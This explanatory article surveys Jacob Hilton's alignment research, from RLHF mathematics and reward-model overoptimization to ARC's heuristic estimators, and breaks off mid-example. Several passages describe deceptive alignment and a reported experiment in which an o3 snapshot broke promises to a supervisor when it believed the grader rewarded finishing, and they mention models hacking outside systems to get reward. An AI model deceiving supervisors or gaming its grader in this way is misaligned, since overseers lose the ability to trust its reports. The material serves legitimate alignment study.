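# Jacob Hilton's writing on alignment theory and deep learning

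## The author, the site and where his work appears

Jacob Hilton is a mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He trained in set theory, worked at OpenAI on language models that learn from human judgements, and is now at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. He publishes on his personal site (jacobh.co.uk), the related discussion forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and ARC's blog, as well as in research papers. Most of his writing concerns how far human judgement can steer an AI system, and what could be used where human judgement is not enough.

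### Career

Hilton took his PhD at Leeds in 2016 under John Truss. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jacob Haim Hilton* lists his thesis as "Combinatorics of countable ordinal topologies". Ordinals extend counting past infinity, so the subject is pure set theory, far from machine learning. He then seems to have worked at Jane Street, a trading firm, but this is less certain than the rest because the only biography that includes it is LLMpeople's *Jacob Hilton*, a profile the site marks as unreviewed.

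At OpenAI he worked on learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network), according to *Jacob Hilton*, a short biography from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The biography gives no dates, but his publications narrow them down. In October 2022 he posted a paper with Leo Gao and John Schulman, both of OpenAI. By June 2023 he was advertising jobs at ARC with Mark Xu and Paul Christiano, ARC's founder.

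Hilton later ran ARC as executive director. Christiano returned to that post in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. ARC's current staff page lists Christiano as executive director and president, and Hilton as one of five full-time researchers. It also lists Christiano on a three-person board with Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin. Older profiles of Hilton, including those from MATS and LLMpeople, still call him executive director.

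### The vocabulary of his work

Much of Hilton's writing assumes the reader knows how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark which they prefer. The developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well under the reward model, which can grade millions of answers without a person reading them.

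Usually they don't let the score run free. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\pi$ the model after it, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score for answer $y$ to request $x$, then the training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

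The first term is the average score. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Suppose the trained model gives only answers that together made up half of the original model's probability, and keeps their relative frequencies. Each of these answers is then twice as likely as before, and the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a language model that drifts far enough will tend to find answers that get high scores from the reward model but would not get them from people. A simpler way to use a reward model is to draw $n$ answers and keep the one with the top score (best-of-$n$ sampling), and Hilton has also written about how far that moves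 the distribution.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how performance changes with model size, data or compute. It is often a power law, in which error is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$ for compute $C$. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by about 11%. Scaling laws are attractive because researchers can fit the curve on small models, which take little compute to train, and extrapolate to larger ones, though the curve may not hold outside the range they measured.

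RLHF also needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. This is fairly easy for a limerick but much harder for a long program with one subtle security hole. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge unaided, such as by giving the human judge an AI assistant that points out flaws.

Better judging of a model's answers would not solve deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it is in training, but is disposed to act otherwise later. Such a model can give the same answers as an honest one to every question the trainers ask, so even expert scoring of those answers cannot distinguish the two. If anything can, it is some fact about the inside of the network. This largely explains why Hilton, who spent his years at OpenAI on human feedback, would move to an organisation that studies weights.

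### jacobh.co.uk and the note of 2017

One of Hilton's LessWrong posts links to a mathematical note on jacobh.co.uk, *Stationary algorithmic probability* (2017), which he wrote with a collaborator identified in the discussion only as Janos. The note came out of a workshop on logical uncertainty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. Logical uncertainty concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

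The note takes up a problem, and a title, from a paper by a physicist-minded mathematician. Müller (2006), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, wanted to remove an arbitrary choice from a standard definition of simplicity. Take a computer $U$ and feed it coin flips as its program. Some outputs will turn up more often than others, because coin flips hit a short program more often than a long one. The algorithmic probability of a string $s$ is its total chance of coming out,

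$$P_U(s)=\sum_{x\,:\,U(x)=s}2^{-|x|},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of program $x$ in bits. Simple strings have high probability and random-looking ones have low probability.

The arbitrary choice is $U$, which can be any universal computer, meaning one that can imitate every other computer when its input starts with the right prefix. Switching universal computers changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor, which theorists mostly ignore. Müller's example shows how large that constant can be. Let $s$ be the result of a million coin tosses. On a sensible machine $U_{\text{nice}}$, the probability of $s$ is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Another machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if its input is the single bit 0, and if the first bit is 1, it runs $U_{\text{nice}}$ on the rest of the input. This machine is also universal, and on it $s$ has a probability of at least one half. $U_{\text{bad}}$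 is obviously rigged to favor $s$, but both machines are equally valid choices under the theory.

Müller noticed that $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs only one extra bit to imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$, while $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs all million bits of $s$ to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$. So he set up a random walk over all universal computers. After reading one bit, a computer behaves from then on like some other computer, and the walk moves to that one. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal computer, the walk takes that bit. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, spending a fixed long-run share of its time at each computer, those shares would make natural weights. Contrived computers would get little weight, and averaging $P_U(s)$ over all computers with these weights would give a probability for $s$ that didn't depend on the choice of $U$.

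It doesn't settle. Müller constructed a chain of computers $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which each passes to the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1. In his illustration, the probabilities are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. Their product is about 0.29, so a walk that enters at $M_1$ has about a 29% chance of continuing down the chain forever. He compared it to a computer virus, since each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

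A participant at the 2017 workshop pointed out that Müller's walk penalizes computers that are hard to simulate but not those that are bad at simulating others. Some natural changes to the transition probabilities removed the virus-like counterexample, so a better-designed walk over the same computers might settle after all.

Hilton and Janos proved that none of the random walks in a certain family has a stationary distribution. They also ruled out null recurrence, in which a walk without a stationary distribution is still certain to return to its starting point, but only after an infinite average wait.

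Their theorem does rest on an assumption, and the assumption carries most of the weight. The walk must look the same if someone relabels the outputs of every computer by a fixed computable rule, for instance by swapping two strings wherever they occur. One of the comments under the post contains a short argument that shows what this does. Let $T$ be the table of transition probabilities, $\Gamma$ a relabelling, and $\pi$ a stationary distribution, so that $T\pi=\pi$. Because relabelling leaves the walk unchanged, $T\Gamma\pi=\Gamma T\pi=\Gamma\pi$, which makes $\Gamma\pi$ stationary as well. But a connected walk of this kind has at most one stationary distribution, so $\Gamma\pi=\pi$, and every relabelled version of a computer has the same probability as the original. Each computer has infinitely many relabelled versions. Infinitely many equal probabilities can sum to at most 1 only if all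 of them are zero, and then there is no distribution. (The short argument gives only this weaker conclusion; excluding null recurrence takes the longer proof.)

Müller thought the assumption was fair. He had a symmetry argument of his own, read the relabelling as just renaming the objects that the strings describe, and concluded that any attempt to remove the machine-dependence would run into the same ambiguity. A commenter on the 2017 post disagreed, arguing that the world should not be expected to look the same to somebody who starts from a needlessly complicated computer. The objection has some merit, but dropping the symmetry altogether makes success too easy. If every computer jumps to one favourite machine with probability one half, the walk settles at once, but the choice of favourite is as arbitrary as the choice of $U$ was.

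The discussion also includes an attempt that allows the weights to sum to infinity. It scores a computer by how briefly it and each other machine can imitate one another, adding up $2^{-d(M,M')-d(M',M)}$ over all $M'$, where $d$ is the length in bits of the shortest prefix that makes one machine imitate the other. Each machine's score is finite, but the high scorers are machines that excel at imitating variants of themselves, which doesn't match the intended meaning of "natural". The thread left open whether the problem has a good answer for some restricted class of machines.

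This work is related to Hilton's later subject, though none of it is about neural networks. At ARC he studies heuristic arguments, which are formal but unproved lines of reasoning that support a numerical estimate and that further arguments can revise. A theory of logical uncertainty would have to include a way to judge how much weight such reasoning deserves.

### The rest of the writing

After the 2017 note, Hilton posted nothing on LessWrong for almost five years, then posted six pieces in 2022. These are his posts since the note and where to find the full text of each, excluding a page for short remarks that he opened in May 2025.

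| Date | Title | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI | LessWrong |
| March 2022 | Procedurally evaluating factual accuracy | LessWrong |
| July 2022 | Deep learning curriculum for large language model alignment | GitHub |
| August 2022 | How much alignment data will we need in the long run? | LessWrong |
| August 2022 | Common misconceptions about OpenAI | LessWrong |
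| October 2022 | Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization | arXiv |
| February 2023 | The effect of horizon length on scaling laws | arXiv |
| June 2023 | ARC is hiring theoretical researchers | ARC's site |
| June 2024 | Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting | ARC's site |
| September 2024 | Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment | ARC's site |
| October 2024 | A bird's eye view of ARC's research | ARC's site |

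Hilton's writing reflects his change of employer. Up to early 2023 he wrote about truthfulness, human data and scaling, and from mid-2023 everything appears on ARC's site. Mark Xu co-wrote the piece on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave on chosen inputs.

The deep learning curriculum, which Hilton put on GitHub, is the only item meant for teaching. Judging by its title, he thought that people who want to align language models should learn how to engineer them, even though he is a set theorist and now works on theory. His post "Common misconceptions about OpenAI" drew 154 comments, about ten times as many as any of his others.

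In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, a summary last revised in October 2023, Hilton put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 1 to 10%. He thought there was a strong case that AI will become very powerful, based on the comparison with the human brain, theoretical reasons to expect neural networks to be able to learn, and the observed gains from more compute. He thought the evidence for misalignment was much less certain. Networks often learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but differed from it elsewhere, and he saw this happening at increasingly high levels of abstraction. But the failures at the time were easy to explain, and more training data looked likely to fix many of them. He expected more data to help with future models to some extent, but acknowledged that it might not be enough.

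He also said in 2023 that he knew of no empirical evidence of power-seeking in the models of the time. By 2026, AI models had hacked outside companies' systems to get a task's reward. This was much closer to power-seeking than anything he had to go on in 2023, though it was not a bid for power. He attributed only about half of the existential risk from AI to misalignment, and the other causes included deliberate misuse by people.

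## Human feedback: how far to optimise and how much to collect

A developer using RLHF has to choose how strongly to optimise a language model for high reward-model scores, and how many human judgements to collect. Hilton worked on both choices while at OpenAI. He and his colleagues produced formulas and measurements for optimisation that other researchers later used and corrected. He also wrote a short post of considerations about how much human feedback to collect, and the argument in the comments matters at least as much as the post.

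### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, without changing the language model's weights. Hilton and Leo Gao set out the mathematics in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), named after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They wanted to measure how far this selection moves the distribution of answers from the original model's, using KL divergence in nats.

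Surprisingly, it doesn't matter what the reward model prefers. Give each answer a quantile $u$, the share of the model's answers that score below it. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers has a quantile below $u$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's quantile has density $n u^{n-1}$. Selection changes nothing else about the answers, and the whole divergence comes from replacing a density of 1 with a density of $n u^{n-1}$:

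$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals $-1/n$. For $n=16$, the KL divergence is $2.773-0.938\approx1.84$ nats. Sampling only from the top sixteenth of the model's answers would give a divergence of the full $\ln 16$. Best-of-16 gives less because about 36% of the time none of the sixteen draws lands in the top sixteenth.

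The divergence grows very slowly with $n$, from about 3.2 nats for best-of-64 to 10 nats for best-of-60,000. On tasks such as summarisation, Hilton and Gao could typically get to about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall. Matching that with best-of-$n$ would mean drawing 60,000 answers per request, which is impractical. But best-of-$n$ does well for small amounts of optimisation. Hilton helped to build WebGPT, a 2021 version of GPT-3 that browsed the web before answering, and it did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning. This may be partly because it could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

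Hilton and Gao also had an efficient way to measure the true quality of best-of-$n$ winners. Their method is to draw $N$ answers once, have people judge them all, and average the winner's judged quality over every possible subset of size $n$. The answer ranked $k$-th from the bottom wins in $\binom{k-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ subsets, so its judged quality gets that fraction of the weight. The same judgements can be used for every $n$ up to $N$, which avoids running best-of-$n$ many times and having people judge each winner.

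The divergence formula requires that no single answer has a positive probability. Hilton and Gao stated this condition, but language models always violate it, because any answer they can give is a finite string with a positive probability. Much of the later literature treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In the extreme case, a model always gives the same answer, so the best of sixteen answers is also that answer and the true divergence is 0, while the formula gives 1.84. In an example from the paper, a model gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability. The divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, however many answers one draws, but the formula's value grows without limit.

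The formula's error depends on how often answers repeat. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no answer has probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. For best-of-16, if no answer is likelier than one in a million, the overshoot is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate enough for paragraph-length answers to open-ended requests, but badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

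### Why the true reward rises and then falls

A developer who knows how far a model has moved still doesn't know whether its answers have improved. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how answer quality changed as they optimised the GPT-3 models of the time. Having people judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for OpenAI's InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

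The gold score went up and then came down, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the original model, and the gold score set to 0 at the start, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much real improvement the proxy delivers early on, and $\beta$ how quickly that improvement erodes. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

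Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$, and the new results matched the curve's prediction. The reinforcement learning curve has infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation, and the constants changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict how high the gold score would peak. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

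The KL penalty, the standard protection against overoptimisation, did not help in their setup. It let the language model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. Its effect was like stopping training early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

To explain the fall, they used an existing classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly selects for noise. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of any gain in score is real, but under these assumptions true quality never goes down. The decline must have another cause. They thought the main one was that optimisation takes the model to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always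 better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where people wanted short ones. This explanation fits the smaller $\beta$ of larger proxies, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

It also suggests a remedy, which is to collect new comparisons as the model moves. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, and if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, then the final score is

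$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k.$$

The gain from using $k$ rounds instead of one is $\beta d\ln k$, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula must fail for large $k$, where each round becomes too short for the fitted curve to apply.

The study's main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that its gold model doesn't capture mistakes in human judgement. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that matched their labels perfectly would still reward such answers. Gao and colleagues also left out models that actively manipulate the reward model, because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do it. They cautioned that the fitted curves might no longer hold once models could.

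Later models have moved in that direction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 had learned to aim for what the grader rewards, the grader being the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They took snapshots from a training run that had no safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

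A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the fine-tuning, so the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. These figures don't describe the released o3, which did have safety training, but they show a problem that the 2022 curves leave out. More data improves a proxy that is wrong about unfamiliar answers, but a model that aims at the grader behaves perfectly as long as the grader is right and present.

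### How much alignment data

The 2022 experiments had an unlimited supply of labels, but real labels come from people. In August 2022, a month after posting his deep learning curriculum, Hilton considered how many human labels alignment will need in the long run.

Hilton started from outer alignment, which means that the training objective itself favours the behaviour people want. He argued that with a generic objective such as reinforcement learning, this depends on data quality. Outer alignment holds if some aligned policy gets a higher average reward on the training data than every unaligned policy, and errors in the data can break it. Researchers mostly worry about errors on tasks that are too hard for people to judge. These errors reward models for deceiving the judges, and they get worse as models become more capable. Hilton shared this worry but thought that ordinary carelessness could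 be just as catastrophic, because even a perfect method for supervising AI does no good if the people carrying it out label the examples wrongly.

The safeguards against carelessness depend on the amount of data. If alignment takes a vast number of labels, developers will have to delegate the work, which means choosing whom to trust with which task, catching people who insert errors on purpose, checking quality, and designing instructions and interfaces that make mistakes less likely. If it takes only a few labels, developers can examine each one closely and might even involve the public in choosing them. Hilton expected that in practice developers would collect a lot of mediocre data and a little very good data, so the question becomes how likely alignment is for a given mix of the two.

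He had arguments both for needing less human feedback and for needing more. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and careful labels may matter only in the last few rounds of training. In the limit, developers could teach a model everything about how people evaluate answers without using any labels, and then need only a handful to point it at the result of that evaluation, because the instruction to do what people intend contains very little information for a model that already understands it. The arguments for more feedback were that reinforcement learning uses data inefficiently, since a reward carries little information, that methods relying on model-written data might be unstable, and that a model that knows how it is evaluated may find the evaluation easier to exploit.

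Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the wastefulness using video games and a toy task instead of human feedback. Game scores are awkward for scaling laws because they don't rise evenly with skill. In the shooting game StarPilot, reaching a score of 5 or 10 takes some ability to aim and dodge, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more. So they replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, the least compute needed to reach that score with a model of any size in the same family. After an initial stretch of training, intrinsic performance $I$ followed
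$$I^{-c}=A\,N^{-p}+B\,E^{-q}$$
for a model with $N$ parameters and $E$ interactions with the game, where the other letters are fitted constants. The second term remains even for an infinitely large model, so increasing model size can reduce the interactions needed only by a limited amount. On StarPilot's hard mode, they extrapolated that an infinitely large model would need about half as many interactions as their largest real one, which is still roughly 10,000 times as many as a person, although a person already knows how to see. They also varied the horizon length $h$, the number of steps over which the algorithm credits an action with later rewards, in a task of labelling handwritten digits. The data needed grew roughly as $a+bh$, so it becomes proportional to the horizon only once the horizon is long. This matters for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, some of which multiply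 the training requirement by an "effective horizon length". Because intrinsic performance is defined as an amount of compute, it can't be used to predict how well a bigger run will play. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, got around this by comparing agents on the same levels and giving them chess-style Elo ratings, which they could extrapolate across a hundredfold increase in compute.

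These results don't settle how much human data alignment needs, because the networks learned from scratch and language models don't. In the comments on the 2022 post, one reader thought a few hundred hours of feedback was a good target. Hilton shared the intuition that alignment would ultimately need little data, but was less worried about the cost. RLHF at the time already used thousands of hours, and he thought developers would probably be willing to spend more than 1% of their training costs on alignment, "essentially because people don't want to die". That would pay for over a hundred times as much data.

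The same reader made the more basic complaint that anyone could train an aligned model with perfect labels for every situation it will meet, but nobody has such labels. Real solutions have to use data that people can obtain and work in situations the data doesn't cover. Another commenter pointed out that many policies fit any given dataset equally well, and some of those are bad.

Hilton replied that he was only restating the definition of outer alignment for the case where it depends mostly on the data. He agreed that good data doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside that data. He had some sympathy with this as an objection to the usual division of alignment into outer alignment and robustness, but he didn't think it counted against using data quality to think about outer alignment. He also noted that several leading proposals for supervising advanced AI, including debate, use generic objectives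 and would fail in practice without good enough data.

The reply works as a defence of his definition, but it concedes most of what the commenters cared about. The o3 experiment is a concrete case of their point. If the grader always rewards honesty, more careful labelling can't separate an honest model from one that wants to please the grader. The experiment also counts against the most economical route in Hilton's own list, teaching a model all about its evaluation and then adding a few labels. The invented documents taught o3 about its grader in just this way, and the late snapshot used what it had learned to decide when to lie. (ARC's later idea of training on estimates deduced from a network's weights is another attempt to reach failures that sampled data miss.)

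### Truthfulness as practice

Earlier in 2022, in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton had proposed practising on a smaller problem by building language models that are useful for a wide range of tasks, competitive with the best systems of the day, and truthful, meaning they rarely state falsehoods. He thought this work would be most valuable if transformative AI was around 10 to 40 years away and arrived gradually.

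Hilton had practical experience of the difficulty from WebGPT, since judging whether a claim is accurate takes careful checking. OpenAI reported that even best-of-4 sampling against WebGPT's reward model made people noticeably more likely to prefer its answers, but preferring an answer is easier than verifying it. In March 2022 Hilton asked for research on evaluating factual accuracy "procedurally", that is, by a set procedure. A student who took up the request later decided that this kind of work didn't apply directly to aligning very powerful systems.

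One commenter on the truthfulness proposal had a similar reservation, arguing that making a model reliable on the kinds of questions it trains on is ordinary machine learning, which the field would do without any thought of AGI. Hilton accepted that the work might miss some of the worst failures. In a discussion of the post, he explained that by catching misalignment early he had meant the frightening kinds, such as seeking power or deliberately deceiving people to win their approval, and that he had seen no clear signs of either in the language models of the time. The late o3 snapshot, which broke its word when it believed the grader would reward that, comes close to this kind of deception, though it sought a grader's approval rather than a person's.

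## Explaining a network by estimating its behaviour

A developer can learn from human feedback how a model behaves on inputs somebody has tried. At ARC, Hilton has worked on deducing a model's behaviour from its weights, which could in principle also cover inputs nobody has tried. Proof would be ideal, but he doesn't think proofs about large networks are realistic. ARC is therefore looking for a kind of reasoning that is weaker than proof but still has exact rules.

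### Estimates that can be overturned

The idea comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which predates Hilton's time at ARC. The paper starts from the proof verifier, a program that checks whether a purported proof of a mathematical statement is valid. Without a valid proof or disproof, the verifier gives no information about whether the statement is true. The paper proposes a counterpart called a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it. The estimator always returns a number, which is its best estimate of the expression's value given those arguments.

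The guesses rest on the presumption of independence. Without an argument that two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are connected, the estimator treats them as independent and takes $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ to be $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$.

For example, we can estimate how many pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13, lie between 10,000 and 10,100. About one in 9.2 numbers of that size is prime. If we assume that whether $x$ is prime has no effect on whether $x+2$ is, both are prime about one time in 85, so we should expect about 1.2 pairs. There are in fact four, but an estimate can easily be off by that much through chance. The same reasoning also gives about 1.2 pairs of primes that differ by one, $x$ and $x+1$, but there are none, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

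The second estimate was reasonable, but it became worthless once someone mentioned even numbers. A new argument can't overturn a correct proof in this way. Because any heuristic argument may leave out something that another includes, the estimator takes a set of arguments, whereas a verifier needs only one proof.

More arguments don't always improve the estimate. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and nothing else is known, so the estimate of $A+B+C$ is 0. A proof that $A=1$ raises the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so the valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which true arguments to present can usually skew the estimate on purpose.

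Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator with all six. The difficulty appears even in small logic circuits, where the simplest method treats every gate as independent of the others. In their three-input example, it gives a probability of 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1, when the true figure is 2/8, because two of the gates share an input. Their version that accepts advice about which correlations to track often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Existing theories of logical uncertainty, the topic of Hilton's 2017 workshop, didn't solve the problem. They mostly base trust on track records, so the argument about primes would be trusted only after similar arguments had predicted well.

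Hilton joined the search for a definition with *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, in which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Take the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. With nothing else to go on, each digit averages 4.5 and the estimate is 90. Working out that the first digit is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty calculations it reaches the true value, 78. But at the outset, the estimator's guess at its own later estimate should also be 90, because if it expected to come down it should have come down already. With $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ for the estimate of $Y$ given the arguments $\Pi$, this property is called iterated estimation:

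$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi')\quad\text{whenever }\Pi'\subseteq\Pi.$$

A companion property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's guess at another quantity $X$, made from the same arguments or fewer, doesn't help predict its error on $Y$. Both properties concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so an estimator might satisfy them just by treating such questions as a special case. They also barely constrain its estimates on simple inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that outsiders can check, in which errors must average out over a known distribution of problems. This ran into barriers on both test problems. For the expected product of correlated normal variables, finding the right weights to combine just two estimates is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.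 For the permanent, which is like a determinant without the minus signs, the best-fitting combination of estimates was sometimes negative for matrices whose entries were all positive. The researchers concluded that the checkable version was unlikely to succeed, which left the original principle without a satisfactory formal statement.

### Why not prove it?

In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Hilton argued against falling back on proofs while the definition is still missing. He used an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, whose work ARC had supported. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a simple algorithmic task, and then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof runs through every possible input and gives the tightest bound. The shortest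 gives a bound of 0%. In between, proofs that use the network's structure give a better bound for their length. Hilton liked this result because it fits the mathematician's intuition that shorter proofs offer more insight. But the best available bound got looser as the proofs got shorter, and he thought this would rule out guarantees for large networks.

A proof about a network has to allow for every way in which its parts might interact, even when the interaction is incidental to the behaviour in question, and has to allow for the worst case of each. Suppose an image network has a neuron that detects curves, and this neuron feeds a later one that also detects curves. To guarantee anything about the later neuron, a proof must rule out a third neuron that cancels the first. Researchers who study such circuits assume there isn't one unless they find it. Ruling it out would mean proving a lack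 of structure, which is hard throughout mathematics. For example, a tenth of the digits of $\pi$ ought to be zeros, because nothing suggests otherwise, but in 2024 a proof was thought to be far out of reach.

A heuristic explanation makes the researchers' assumption explicit, which is that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. The explanation can change when someone points out more. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) tried this on the same kind of network, a model trained to output the largest of $k$ whole numbers, and estimated the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Wu's explanation roughly follows one of the proofs, but approximates an error term that the proof bounds. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. The comparison is a little unfair, since a lower bound is not meant to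 be a best guess, and Wu's estimate comes with no guarantee that it hasn't missed something.

### Surprise accounting

If a heuristic explanation doesn't have to be a proof, it needs some other standard of quality, or any plausible story would do. Hilton's standard is surprise accounting. It asks how surprising a fact still is once the explanation is known, and charges the explanation for any coincidences it relies on:

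$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits, where an event of probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$. A correctly called coin toss is one bit.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven AND or OR gates with NOTs scattered among them, and a final gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all $2^8=256$ possible combinations of inputs.

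| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOTs in the two halves line up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each has a surprise of one bit. A first improvement is to specify that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the surprise of each output falls to $\log_2(1/0.75)\approx0.415$ bits.

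The next pattern concerns the NOTs. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT on it, and in later layers either both do or neither does. Partner wires therefore tend to carry opposite values. Their correlation is $-1$ at the first layer and halves with each layer of gates, because the estimate doesn't yet use any pattern in the gates themselves. By the final gate it is $-0.125$, and the chance of TRUE is $0.75+0.25\times0.125=0.78125$. Checking the 15 pairs takes 15 bits and this estimate saves 15.08, a net gain of 0.08 bits.

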